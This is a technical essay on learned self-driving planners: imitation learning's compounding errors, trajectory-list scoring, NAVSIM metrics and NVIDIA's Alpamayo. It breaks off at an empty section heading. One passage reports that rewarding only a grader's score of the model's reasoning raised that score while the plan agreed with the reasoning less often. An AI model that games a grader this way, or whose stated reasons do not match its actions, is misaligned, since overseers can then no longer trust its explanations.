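A network can easily learn the wrong reasons to brake, because many things in a video coincide with braking without causing it. In a February 2026 talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy gave the turn signal of the car in front as a correct reason. In a June 2026 talk with the same title, he gave the movement of tree branches as a wrong one. He also pointed out that leading language models handle a million or a few million tokens in a data centre, while Tesla's network has to run on a computer in the car.

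Tesla relies on its fleet to supply enough examples. By Elluswamy's estimate, the cars could provide 500 years (4.4 million hours) of driving every day, about 60,000 times as much as DAVE-2 had in total. Most of this driving is uneventful, so Tesla collects only selected clips. To choose them, it can use small networks in the cars to detect particular situations, such as a school bus, and it can also compare what its model predicted with what then happened.

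The figure of two billion has the same flaw as the count of 10^196 driving sequences. Two frames taken a thirty-sixth of a second apart are nearly identical, and most patches show sky, road surface or buildings. In *Driving on Registers*, Kirby, Boulch and colleagues (2026) compressed each camera's image into a small fixed set of tokens before planning, and their system matched or beat strong competitors on three benchmarks. This is good evidence that ordinary driving needs far less input than the cameras produce, but weaker evidence about rare situations, where the decisive detail may occupy a few pixels that compression could discard.

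### How small mistakes grow

Pomerleau warned that a network trained only on good driving will not learn to recover from mistakes. Suppose a network leaves the car pointing one degree too far to the right. At 50 km/h, the car drifts 24 centimetres sideways every second. Human drivers mostly stay near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few images taken from half a metre to the right, and the network steers less accurately there. Its next mistake is likely to be larger and to take the car to a position that is even rarer in the recordings, a problem researchers call *compounding error*.

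Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out a limit on the damage in 2010. Suppose a policy makes H choices in a row and, in situations that the human driver would reach, picks a different action from the driver with probability at most ε. The argument then has three steps:

1. The probability of at least one wrong choice is at most H × ε.
2. In the worst case, the car never recovers from a wrong choice, which leads to at most H bad steps.
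3. The expected number of bad steps is therefore at most H × Hε = H²ε.

If a car makes ten choices a second and gets one in 10,000 wrong, the worst case is one bad step in ten seconds of driving and 36 in a minute, which is 36 times as many in six times as long. A car that always recovered immediately would average 0.01 bad steps in ten seconds and 0.06 in a minute.

This limit is useful when the policy chooses from a list, such as the 91 actions in GPUDrive, but not when steering is continuous. If the driver steers by 2 degrees and the network by 2.003, the mismatch counts as an error, so the network is wrong at practically every step even though it drives almost perfectly.

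Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, measured how far apart the two actions are instead. They proved that errors can then grow exponentially. In the problems they constructed, a learner can reduce its error on the expert's recordings to a small value ε. But for any method that produces a simple policy, at least one of the problems leads to an error in operation of at least

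C × 1.05^H × ε

where C is a constant. The growth continues up to a ceiling that depends on how abruptly the policy can change its actions. After 100 choices the factor 1.05^H is about 130, and after 600 it is about 5 trillion.

The theorem assumes that the learner has only the recordings, so it can't try out actions or ask the expert for advice, and that it doesn't know how the system responds to the controls. A "simple" policy is smooth, meaning that it reacts similarly to similar situations. It also considers only the present state, and adds the same amount of randomness everywhere or none at all. The theorem also assumes that the expert's behaviour is equally smooth. The result holds even for very stable systems, in which any disturbance dies away quickly both under the expert's control and with no control at all.

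A simplified example from the same work shows where the growth comes from. Let x be the current error, and suppose that the system multiplies it at each step by either 1.05 or −1.05. The recordings don't reveal which, because the expert never made an error. If the policy subtracts 1.05x, it removes the error completely in the first case but turns it into −2.1x in the second. No fixed multiple of x works for both, and in at least one case the error grows by 5 per cent or more at every step. (The full proof uses a more complicated system that is stable on its own.)

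A less simple policy can avoid this problem. If it alternates between subtracting 1.05x and adding 1.05x, the error disappears within two steps in both cases. A policy with a memory could use the change in the error to determine the right correction. Simchowitz and colleagues also tested two techniques common in robotics. A *diffusion policy* starts with random noise and refines it into an action, and *action chunking* commits to several actions before using a new observation. On their hard problem, ordinary imitation got worse in operation even as its error on the recordings fell. A diffusion policy did better, and chunks of four or eight actions improved it further.

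Better data can also help. Plain imitation works if the recordings cover the area around the expert's usual path densely enough, and its error when driving then grows at most in proportion to the time horizon.

Driving may not be one of the bad cases. Engineers know how a car responds to steering, and Tesla's network has a memory, so two of the theorem's assumptions need not hold. But the theorem also assumes stability that a car lacks, since a car doesn't return to its lane when nobody steers. For systems that may be unstable without control, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that errors can grow exponentially with any policy that learns only from recordings, including one with a memory.

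Developers of driving systems have long added the missing examples artificially. Bojarski and colleagues mounted cameras to the left and right of the central one and distorted images to imitate a car that was off-centre or pointing the wrong way. They paired each of these images with a steering command that would bring the car back within two seconds. The distortion treated everything below the horizon as flat ground, so cars and trees looked wrong, but the network still learned to recover. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) at the driver-assistance company comma.ai went further by building simulators from real driving data and training the policy in situations that its own actions had produced.

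### Repeating the last action

Drivers mostly keep doing what they were doing a moment earlier. A network can therefore achieve a low training error by continuing the car's current motion, a shortcut that researchers call the *copycat problem*. Suppose a driver follows another car at a steady speed for a minute, then brakes for two seconds. At ten samples a second, "keep the present speed" is correct for 600 of the 620 samples. On the road, a car that relies on this shortcut brakes too late and may not move off again after a stop.

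Pomerleau dealt with a small version of this in ALVINN. One input indicated whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image, and one output had to indicate the same for the current image. This rarely changed, so the network could have copied the input to the output without using the image. Pomerleau therefore set the input to random values early in training, and supplied the real ones only after the network had learned to use the image.

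Tests against recordings can miss the problem. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found that the simple driving in the nuScenes dataset leads end-to-end systems to make too little use of what they perceive. Distance from the human driver's path is also a poor measure of safety, as the research organisation KE:SAI explains in *Making Progress Measurable* (2026). Suppose a recorded driver travels at 50 km/h for four seconds. A plan that stays in the lane but is 10 per cent slower is off by an average of 2.8 metres, while one that matches the driver's speed but drifts steadily to two metres to the side, perhaps onto the pavement, is off by an average of only one metre.

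In November 2026 KE:SAI published a complete training recipe that addresses the copycat problem, along with the code, the trained model and a log of more than 50 experiments. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a network with 68 million parameters that receives the front camera's current image and one from a second earlier. It can also receive the car's speed and up to three target points, 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead on the route. Target points make another shortcut possible, because a network can steer towards them without using the camera images, even when a point lies off the road.

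KE:SAI therefore withholds both kinds of information at first. The network first learns to recognise its surroundings from images alone. Training then adds a planner that receives the car's speed but no target points. In the last stage, the planner receives target points while the part that processes images stays fixed. Even then, training drops each point with a probability of 91 per cent, so all three are missing in 0.91³, or about 75 per cent, of the examples. With the same amount of computation, this worked better than providing the target points from the start.

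Without target points, the network can't predict which branch of a fork the driver will take. Training it to minimise the average distance would produce a path between the two branches, as with the van in the middle of the street. KE:SAI instead uses a diffusion planner, which can learn both branches and pick one when it drives.

Training takes less than a day on eight graphics processors and uses about 1,800 hours of public recordings. In the simulator AlpaSim, the policy scored higher than NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1, which had 80,000 hours of selected driving data, and its successor, Alpamayo 1.5. Across six benchmarks, with the same parameters on each, it performed about as well as the best published policies that also used only imitation and weren't tuned for a particular benchmark. The Alpamayo models differ in their networks as well as their training, so the comparison can't isolate the benefit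 of introducing speed late, but it does show that having 44 times as much data didn't make up for the other differences in Alpamayo 1's design.

A policy that avoids these shortcuts may still fail in unfamiliar situations. In a talk from September 2026 that appears in KE:SAI's *Talks*, Andreas Geiger reported a test of several earlier driving policies in the CARLA simulator, using objects and scenarios absent from their training. The policies performed much worse, because they had memorised how to avoid particular obstacles and did not react to new ones.

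### The case for a single network

Elluswamy's main argument for end-to-end learning is that engineers can't write down what people want from a driver. He gives the example of a large puddle on a two-way road. Driving around it means entering the oncoming lane, which a rule would normally forbid, but the road is clear and the driver can see far ahead. A hand-written planner needs a penalty for the puddle, another for the oncoming lane, and some way of adjusting both for visibility. In Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Elluswamy calls such choices "mini-trolley problems" and says a network can learn the right values from human driving.

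A single network also avoids losing information between perception and planning. In another of Elluswamy's videos, a car waits for a line of chickens to cross, including one that has fallen behind. In a third, the car backs up and goes around geese standing still on the road. The movement of a bird's legs may reveal what it is about to do, but a conventional perception program would probably pass on only its position and speed. With one network, training can use an error in the final steering command to correct every earlier stage, including image processing. The computing time is also predictable, whereas a search may take longer in a complicated scene.

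The most impressive of these videos shows a car ahead losing control on a highway. The Tesla begins to brake, at roughly 4 metres per second squared, while the other car is still moving out of its path, before that car hits the barrier and bounces back. Elluswamy also said in June 2026 that the first version Tesla released in China had no Chinese training data. These examples show that the network can handle some situations for which nobody wrote a rule. But Tesla selected them, so they don't show how often the network fails. The crash rates that Tesla publishes depend heavily on the choice of comparison.

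A system that learns values from human drivers also learns from their faults. In *DriveZero*, Wang (2026) argues that the quality and variety of the recordings limit what an imitating system can do. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a common remedy, which is to start with imitation and then use reinforcement learning to improve the policy in rare and dangerous situations. Elluswamy has also presented reinforcement learning in simulation as a use for Tesla's tools, so the present system may rely less on pure imitation than version 12 did.

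Nebot and Berrio Perez find Tesla's software strong at immediate reactions and weaker at planning ahead. It sometimes prepares too late for a turn that requires several lane changes. Elluswamy used almost exactly this situation in 2021 to demonstrate the search planner, which simulated thousands of ways to make two lane changes before a left turn. A network that outputs only the next action has to learn from examples to move over now for a turn half a minute away.

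The usual objection to end-to-end systems is that engineers can't tell why the system did something. With TreeIRL, they can go back to the list of scored candidates, but a network that outputs two numbers produces no such list. Waymo has a separate objection to relying on such a network alone. Elluswamy replies to the first objection that the same network can produce other outputs on request, such as a three-dimensional model of the surroundings, the state of traffic lights, or an explanation in words. If the car drives too close to a parked vehicle, engineers can check whether the network misjudged the vehicle's shape. In June 2026 he went further, saying that such reasoning traces allow Tesla to make guarantees about rare situations.

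The reply is convincing about finding faults, but much less so about providing guarantees. A correct model of the parked vehicle shows that the network contains the information, but not that the steering command depends on it. Elluswamy calls these outputs auxiliary, and said in February that Tesla can detach them when the car is driving. Each car also has two chips that run copies of the network and check each other. This protects against a broken chip, but both copies will tend to make the same mistake.

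Elluswamy considers evaluation the hardest problem, because a system can drive safely for a year and then make one serious error. He warns that a network can do very well in open-loop tests and still drive badly. Tesla therefore trained a second network as a simulator. It takes recent video and the car's actions and generates what all eight cameras would show next, so the driving network can respond to the consequences of its own decisions. Engineers use it to replay old failures, such as a car passing too close to a person walking a dog at night, and to make a vehicle in a recorded scene suddenly cut in. The simulator can learn from bad driving as well as good, so it has more usable data than a policy trained to imitate good driving. But its data comes from the same fleet, so its predictions are least reliable for events the fleet has rarely recorded.

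## Choosing from a fixed list of trajectories: from VADv2 to SparseDriveV2

A network that learns from human drivers can still choose from a list of candidates that engineers can inspect. Engineers first compile a *trajectory vocabulary*, a fixed list of several thousand trajectories that a car might follow over the next few seconds. The network scores every trajectory for the current scene, and the car follows the highest-scoring one. TreeIRL also picks from a list, but it builds a new list each time and plans only the speed, while a fixed vocabulary also covers steering.

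*VADv2* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) applied this method when most end-to-end planners predicted a single trajectory. It represents a trajectory as a = (x₁, y₁, …, x_T, y_T), the car's positions at T future moments. VADv2 uses six positions half a second apart, so each trajectory covers three seconds. The vocabulary V = {a₁, …, a_N} contains N = 4,096 trajectories. For a situation s, the network estimates π(a_i | s), the probability that the driver in the recordings would choose a_i.

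The usual way to build the list is *k-means clustering*. A program sorts recorded trajectories into N groups around N centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the centres stop moving. The final centres become the vocabulary. *Hydra-MDP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reduced 700,000 recorded trajectories to 8,192 this way, so each entry represents about 85 recordings on average.

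VADv2 builds its list from real trajectories instead of averages. It starts with a random trajectory and repeatedly adds the one whose end point is furthest from those already on the list. In a later version of *VADv2*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of method for building the list changed their benchmark score by only 0.3 points out of 100. With their own method, the closest trajectory on the list was on average 10 centimetres from the one the driver took. A list built from a different dataset worked almost as well, which suggests that the list mostly captures how cars move and depends little on particular roads.

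### Why a list avoids the average

In the earlier van example, half the drivers pass on the left and half on the right. The list contains a trajectory for each pass and one that hits the van. For each recording, training finds the entry a* closest to what the driver did and applies a penalty of −log π(a* | s). The average penalty is 0.69 if the network gives each pass a probability of 50 per cent, and 4.6 if it gives each pass 1 per cent and the collision course 98 per cent. Training therefore shifts probability towards the two passes, and the car follows one of them.

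Jiang and colleagues tested this by replacing the scoring with a network that predicted one trajectory directly. In an open-loop test, the two versions were 22.5 and 22.3 centimetres from the recorded path after three seconds. Both versions then drove ten routes of about a kilometre each in the CARLA simulator. The driving score, which is the share of the route completed, reduced for each infraction, was 85.1 with the list and 74.6 without it. Ten routes is a small sample, but the gap is large, and it did not appear in the open-loop test.

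### What a NAVSIM score measures

Most later work on trajectory vocabularies reports results on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from 120 hours of recorded driving. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *NAVSIM*, designed it as a compromise between open-loop and closed-loop tests. The planner receives the sensor data for a scene once and commits to a four-second trajectory. A simulated car then follows that trajectory while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score for the scene is

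NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12

where each term lies between 0 and 1:

- NC, no at-fault collision, is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user and 0.5 if it hits a static object.
- DAC, drivable area compliance, is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area.
- EP, ego progress, is the distance covered along the route, as a share of what a strong rule-based planner could safely cover.
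- TTC, time to collision, is 0 if the car would at any moment soon hit something by keeping its speed and heading.
- C, comfort, depends on limits on acceleration and jerk.

A plan that passes every check and makes 80 per cent of the possible progress scores 11/12, or 0.92. The same plan would score 0 if it left the drivable area. The benchmark averages these scores over 12,146 scenes and multiplies the average by 100. Human drivers score 94.8, and a car that keeps its speed and heading scores 20.6.

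Dauner and colleagues removed scenes that were too easy. They also removed scenes in which the human driver scored below 0.8, mainly to exclude faulty annotations. This second filter also removes every close call in which the driver failed the time-to-collision check, because failing it limits the score to 7/12, or 0.58. A scene in which the driver brakes too hard for the comfort limit remains only if the driver makes at least 92 per cent of the possible progress, which is unlikely in an emergency stop. NAVSIM's scenes are harder than average driving, but they contain very few of the emergencies that matter most for safety.

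In NAVSIM, unlike in a closed-loop test, the planner also decides only once, so its errors can't compound. Other drivers move as recorded even if the car cuts them off. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared eight planners on NAVSIM and on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test with 220 short routes in CARLA. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean the same order, but NAVSIM's collision term alone had a correlation of only 0.45 with the Bench2Drive ranking.

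SafeDrive had the best collision term on NAVSIM, but came third overall there and fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution. That explanation fits their results poorly, because SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than two of the planners that ranked above it on Bench2Drive, and the version of Bench2Drive they used does not deduct points for slow driving. Bench2Drive's closed-loop score also combines collisions with route completion, so the study can't show whether a better collision term on NAVSIM means fewer collisions in closed loop.

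### Adding rules to imitation

Imitation teaches a network which trajectory the driver chose, but very little about what is wrong with the others. VADv2 partly corrected this by lowering the probability of trajectories that would hit another road user or cross the edge of the road. Hydra-MDP went much further by training the network to predict the terms of the NAVSIM score from camera images and laser scans. To calculate those terms for training, Li and colleagues simulated every trajectory on the list in every training scene, using the true positions of all objects.

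Simulating all 8,192 trajectories in the list for each of about 103,000 training scenes gives some 840 million drives. In most of them the car makes a manoeuvre that the driver did not make, so the network can learn that an emergency stop would have been safe in a scene where the driver did not brake.

On the road, Hydra-MDP would pick the entry with the highest value of

w₁ log S_im + w₂ log S_NC + w₃ log S_DAC + w₄ log(5 S_TTC + 2 S_C + 5 S_EP)

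where S_im measures similarity to human driving and the other values of S are the network's predictions for each NAVSIM term. Li and colleagues searched for the best weights, and imitation received the smallest, between 0.01 and 0.1. The weights for collisions and the drivable area were between 0.1 and 1. If w₁ is 0.1 and w₂ is 1, halving a trajectory's similarity to human driving costs no more than lowering its collision term from 1 to 0.93.

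Li and colleagues' implementation of VADv2 scored 80.9 on NAVSIM. Learning the rules raised the score to 83.0, and Hydra-MDP reached 86.5 after further changes, mostly to the choice of weights. A version of Hydra-MDP that combined three larger networks won the first NAVSIM competition, which drew 143 teams. But Jiang and colleagues later reported 89.3 for VADv2 itself, so scores from different implementations of the same method can differ by more than the gain from learning the rules.

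*DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner comparison because it changes the training signal while keeping the network and the list of 8,192 trajectories the same.

| Training signal | NAVSIM score | Collision term | Drivable area term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driving only | 82.5 | 97.6 | 91.2 |
| Rules only | 87.2 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
| Both | 88.8 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| Both, then preference training | 90.0 | 98.5 | 98.1 |

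Training on rules alone gave a better total score than imitation alone, but a worse collision score, which Shang and colleagues attribute to aggressive driving. Imitation has a different weakness in emergency braking, because it penalises stopping two metres too late no more than stopping two metres too early. In the last stage, DriveDPO therefore trains on pairs of trajectories. One scores well on both rules and human likeness, and the other is close to what the driver did but scores below 0.3 on the rules. Training raises the probability of the first relative to the second.

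Both systems learn from the same rules that NAVSIM uses to grade them, so neither the training nor the test covers a danger that the rules omit. For example, the original score does not cover traffic lights, so a planner can run a red light without losing points if nothing is in the way.

### SparseDriveV2: 262,144 trajectories

A list of 8,192 trajectories is tiny compared with 91^100 possible sequences, so a planner may make mistakes because the right trajectory isn't on its list. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SparseDriveV2* by training Hydra-MDP with lists of different sizes. They used the second version of NAVSIM, which adds traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping to the score, and doesn't penalise a failure if the human driver failed in the same way.

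| Trajectories on the list | Score | Memory for training |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 85.02 | 9.5 GB |
| 2,048 | 85.80 | 11.5 GB |
| 4,096 | 86.33 | 15.5 GB |
| 8,192 | 86.78 | 23.3 GB |
| 16,384 | 87.35 | 38.9 GB |
| 32,768 | none | more than the 48 GB available |

Each doubling of the list added roughly half a point or more, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off before memory ran out. At this rate, a list of 262,144 trajectories would need about 500 GB of memory.

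Sun and colleagues avoided that problem by splitting each trajectory into a path and a speed profile. A path is a line of points one metre apart, up to 50 metres long, with no timing. A speed profile is eight average speeds, one for each half second. If a profile begins with 10, 9 and 8 metres per second, the car is 5 metres along the path after half a second, 9.5 metres after one second and 13.5 metres after one and a half. Clustering the recorded paths and speeds separately gives 1,024 paths and 256 profiles. Any path can go with any profile, so they represent 1,024 × 256 = 262,144 trajectories.

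The network never scores all of these combinations. It works in two stages:

1. It scores paths and profiles separately, keeping the best 128 paths and 64 profiles. It then examines these again and keeps 20 of each.
2. It combines them into 400 complete trajectories and scores each one against the scene.

The second stage is needed because a path and a speed can each look good but be a bad combination. Crossing a junction may be safe at 30 km/h but cause a collision at 20. In one version of the network, checking the complete trajectories against the scene raised the score from 87.7 to 89.9. In another version, whose first stage already used information about the scene along each path, it raised the score by only 0.2.

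SparseDriveV2 scored 92.0 on the first version of NAVSIM. On the second, it scored 90.1 with corrected evaluation code, or 86.7 with the original code that most earlier results used. It used a small image network with 21.8 million parameters, but outscored versions of Hydra-MDP with a network more than four times as large. On Bench2Drive, it had a driving score of 89.15 and successfully completed 154 of the 220 routes (70.00 per cent). HiP-AD, the next best planner in the comparison, had a driving score of 86.77 and completed 152 (69.09 per cent). Wang and colleagues put the variation between runs of the same planner at about 5 points of driving score, so this closed-loop result is better read as a tie.

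### Should the planner generate its own candidates?

Other researchers argue that a planner should create its trajectories for each scene. *Map-World* (2025) argues that a predefined list limits the variety of plans and makes their quality depend on the list's design. DiffusionDrive, a diffusion planner, starts from noisy versions of a few typical trajectories instead of pure noise. It scored 88.1 on NAVSIM without learning any rules, while Hydra-MDP scored 86.5 with an image network of the same size. Its successor, DiffusionDriveV2, added reinforcement learning and a better scoring network and reached 91.2.

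GTRS scores trajectories from a fixed list together with generated ones. According to Sun and colleagues, its designers chose this because they found that a fixed list was too coarse to adapt to details of the scene, while a handful of generated trajectories covered too few of the possibilities. During training, GTRS randomly leaves out part of the list so that the scoring network learns to score trajectories it has not memorised.

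The NAVSIM results show that a fixed list can compete if it is dense enough. SparseDriveV2 leads DiffusionDriveV2 by only 0.8 points on the first version of the benchmark, but by 2.6 on the second. The evidence that density alone explains this lead is weaker, because SparseDriveV2 also changed its scoring network. Changing the image network can matter more than either density or the scoring network. DriveSuprim, which also uses a fixed list, scores 89.9 with the small image network and 93.5 with a much larger one.

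Generated trajectories do better on one measure of comfort, which checks whether a planner's successive plans fit together smoothly. DiffusionDriveV2 scores 91.0 on it and SparseDriveV2 scores 78.4. A planner that makes a new choice from a list each time can jump between entries, though this may not be inevitable, since VADv2 also chooses from a list and scores 88.1.

Recent systems mix the methods. *Look Only Where You Plan for Real-Time End-to-End Urban Driving* (2026) takes the 8,192 trajectories from GTRS and adds three that its own network predicts for the scene. The scoring network needs no change because it scores each candidate separately. *Auto-JEPA* (2026) keeps 110,335 recorded trajectories in memory and retrieves the 300 that best match the intended manoeuvre.

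### Missing manoeuvres and advance checks

A list built from ordinary driving contains mostly ordinary manoeuvres. If one recording in 100,000 shows a violent swerve, Hydra-MDP's 700,000 trajectories include about seven, and clustering may average them with milder ones. VADv2's method favours unusual end points, which helps with sharp turns, but it ignores how the car gets there. A car that swerves around a child and returns to its lane ends up almost where it would have if it had driven straight on. An emergency stop from 50 km/h at 8 metres per second squared ends about 12 metres ahead, as does a much gentler stop from 35 km/h. In each case, the list may keep only one of the two trajectories.

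SparseDriveV2's split makes rare manoeuvres easier to represent. For example, it can combine hard braking recorded only on straight roads with any curve. But the first scoring stage learns only from human choices, and the rules apply only to the combinations that pass it. A full-braking profile that drivers almost never used must therefore rank among the top 20 of 256 before the network evaluates whether it would prevent a collision.

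The Bench2Drive results give some reason for concern, because SparseDriveV2 succeeded in 75 per cent of the emergency braking scenarios and HiP-AD in 83 per cent, although SparseDriveV2 was better at merging. The percentages are consistent with 60 routes, which would make the difference five routes. SparseDriveV2 learned from imitation alone for this test, so rule-based training might have narrowed the gap. *Look Only Where You Plan for Real-Time End-to-End Urban Driving* handles braking outside the list, with a separate output that can brake harder than the chosen trajectory requires.

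A finite list appeals to safety engineers because a program can examine all of it before the car drives. The program can look for missing manoeuvres, such as a full stop from each speed, and engineers can add them. It can also test whether each trajectory is physically possible. Chen and colleagues argue that every entry in VADv2's list is possible because a car has already driven it. That holds only if the car starts in a state similar to that of the car that drove it. An entry that covers 7 metres in the first half second suits a car at 50 km/h, but a car at 36 km/h would have to accelerate at 16 metres per second squared, which no ordinary tyre allows.

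SparseDriveV2 also creates combinations of path and speed that nobody has driven. Following a path with a radius of 10 metres at 50 km/h requires a sideways acceleration of 19 metres per second squared, about twice what tyres can provide on a dry road. The program therefore has to check each trajectory at each starting speed. With 50 speeds, the 13 million checks would take less than four hours at a thousand a second. The car could then ignore every trajectory that is impossible at its current speed.

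Whether a trajectory is safe depends on the scene, so the car has to check this while driving. Chen and colleagues recommend taking several of the highest-scoring trajectories, removing unsafe ones with hand-written rules, and refining what remains with an optimiser. The lower-ranked choices are often good enough. When Jiang and colleagues always used VADv2's fifth choice instead of its first, the NAVSIM score fell only from 89.3 to 87.5. On a dense list, however, the top five may be nearly identical, so if the first would hit a pedestrian whom the network has failed to detect, the next four probably would too.

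## Generating accelerations and curvatures: NVIDIA's Alpamayo and a test with inserted pedestrians

A planner can also generate a new plan for every scene instead of choosing from a list. No manoeuvre is then ruled out in advance, but the network still has to produce the right one at the right moment. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes such a planner, which also writes a short explanation of each decision. NVIDIA has released several Alpamayo models openly, so outside researchers can test how they react when someone stands in the car's path.

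### Sixty-four pairs of numbers

A plan in Alpamayo-R1 covers 6.4 seconds in 64 steps of a tenth of a second. For each step, the model outputs an acceleration a and a curvature κ (1 divided by the turning radius in metres), so a plan consists of 128 numbers. DAVE-2 also used curvature for steering, but only for the current instant.

NVIDIA first tried training the model on positions, as VADv2 does, but noise in the recorded positions often made the training less stable. Small errors matter because acceleration depends on how the gaps between successive points change. If one recorded point is a centimetre too far forward, the acceleration at that point is wrong by 2 metres per second squared. The software that operates the steering and pedals smooths out such jumps anyway. NVIDIA therefore trains the model on accelerations and curvatures, which it calculates from each recorded drive using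 a fit that suppresses rapid fluctuations.

To turn the numbers back into a path, a program treats the car as a unicycle, a single wheel that rolls wherever it points and can't slide sideways. If the car has speed v, heading θ and position (x, y), its state after a time step Δt is:

- v′ = v + aΔt
- θ′ = θ + κ(vΔt + ½aΔt²)
- x′ = x + ½Δt(v cos θ + v′ cos θ′)
- y′ = y + ½Δt(v sin θ + v′ sin θ′)

The speed changes by the acceleration times the time, and the heading changes by the curvature times the distance covered. The position moves on at the average of the old and new velocities. Suppose a car at 10 metres per second brakes at 4 metres per second squared while following a curve with a radius of 50 metres, so a = −4 and κ = 0.02:

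| Time | Speed | Heading | Distance forward | Distance sideways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10.0 m/s | 0° | 0 m | 0 cm |
| 0.1 s | 9.6 m/s | 1.1° | 0.98 m | 0.9 cm |
| 0.2 s | 9.2 m/s | 2.2° | 1.92 m | 3.6 cm |
| 0.3 s | 8.8 m/s | 3.2° | 2.82 m | 7.9 cm |

Any 128 numbers produce a connected path with no sideways jumps, which a list of positions can't guarantee. NVIDIA calls the plans dynamically feasible, but the equations don't account for the limits of tyre grip, so the model has to learn from its training data not to take bends too fast.

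### From images to a sentence to a plan

A *vision-language model* is a network that takes images and text and answers in text. A *vision-language-action model* also outputs actions. Developers hope the general knowledge in the language model will help a car handle situations that are rare in driving data.

Alpamayo-R1 builds on Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model that NVIDIA trained for robots and vehicles. It reduces a camera image of 448 × 280 pixels to 160 tokens, about a thirtieth of the number that Elluswamy's patches of 5 × 5 pixels would give. From these tokens and the car's recent motion, the model writes a sentence or two of reasoning. A smaller network, the *action expert*, then generates the plan. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, examined the released code and found no separate interface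 between the two parts. The action expert reads the language model's stored intermediate results, which cover the images, the car's motion and the written text. This design allows the action expert to use the text but does not require it to.

Each of NVIDIA's training examples for reasoning links a driving decision to its causes, such as yielding because a pedestrian is about to cross. Annotators choose at most one decision about speed and one about steering from a fixed list. They may cite only causes visible in the two seconds before the decision, because the model won't have later footage either. People labelled roughly a tenth of the 700,000 video clips, and language models labelled the rest.

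During training, the language model also learns to output the plan as 128 tokens, each representing one acceleration or curvature rounded to one of a fixed set of values. Words and motion then form one sequence, and the model learns both by predicting the next token. On the road, producing these tokens one after another would take 222 milliseconds. The action expert takes about 9 milliseconds because it works on all 64 steps at once.

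It uses *flow matching*, a close relative of the diffusion method in KE:SAI's planner. In training, a program mixes a recorded sequence of controls a with random numbers ε:

a_t = t × a + (1 − t) × ε

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the recorded plan. The network receives the mixture, the value of t and the scene, and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the plan, a − ε. When driving, it starts from new random numbers and takes ten steps, each time predicting the direction again and adding a tenth of it. Suppose one of the random numbers is 3 and the right value is −2. The direction is −5, so ten steps of −0.5 lead from 3 to −2.

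This process can represent two good plans, such as passing a van on the left or on the right, without averaging them. The first predictions point between the two. But once the mixture leans left, it most likely came from a driver who went left, so the later predictions point further left. The random starting numbers determine which side the car takes.

### What the reasoning added

NVIDIA compared Alpamayo-R1 with the same kind of model trained on the same clips to output only a plan.

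| | Plan only | Reasoning and plan |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the recorded path, difficult scenes | 0.994 m | 0.868 m |
| Distance from the recorded path, other test scenes | 0.834 m | 0.794 m |
| Simulated runs that left the road | 17% | 11% |
| Simulated runs with a close encounter | 4% | 3% |
| Computing time per plan | 29 ms | 99 ms |

The first row shows the 12 per cent improvement in planning accuracy that NVIDIA highlights. This open-loop result is generous because each model produced six plans and was scored only on the one closest to the human driver's path. A car has to pick one plan without knowing what the driver would have done.

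The simulated runs were closed-loop tests in AlpaSim of 75 difficult 20-second scenarios. The 35 per cent reduction in off-road driving is reasonably clear, since the margins of error are 3 and 2 percentage points. The 25 per cent reduction in close encounters amounts to about one scenario out of 75 and could easily be chance. The average distance between incidents that were the simulated car's fault hardly changed, at 0.86 and 0.87 kilometres.

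The way the model generated its actions mattered more. NVIDIA separately compared a version that output each plan as six learned tokens with one that used flow matching to generate accelerations and curvatures. From the first version to the second, the distance between at-fault incidents rose from 0.59 to 1.27 kilometres, and the share of plans with comfortable acceleration rose from 44 to 97 per cent. The versions differed in both the form of the plan and the method of producing it, so the improvement can't be attributed to either alone.

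NVIDIA then used reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning and its connection to the plan. A language model graded the reasoning. When training rewarded only that grade, the grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the share of cases in which the plan matched the reasoning fell from 62 to 53 per cent. Adding a reward for agreement between the two raised that share to 85 per cent. A further reward for safe plans reduced close encounters from 6.2 to 3.7 per cent.

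The reasoning takes 70 of the 99 milliseconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres in the full 99 milliseconds. NVIDIA measured this latency on an RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell, a powerful graphics card, with only five steps of flow matching. The company also used the model to drive a test car through city traffic, and no human had to intervene.

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) reports that the released version of Alpamayo-R1 did not include the reinforcement learning. Alpamayo 1.5 added it. The successor to Alpamayo 1.5, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters instead of 10 billion, uses six cameras instead of four, and was trained on roughly 115,000 hours of driving instead of 80,000.

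### Putting a pedestrian in the way

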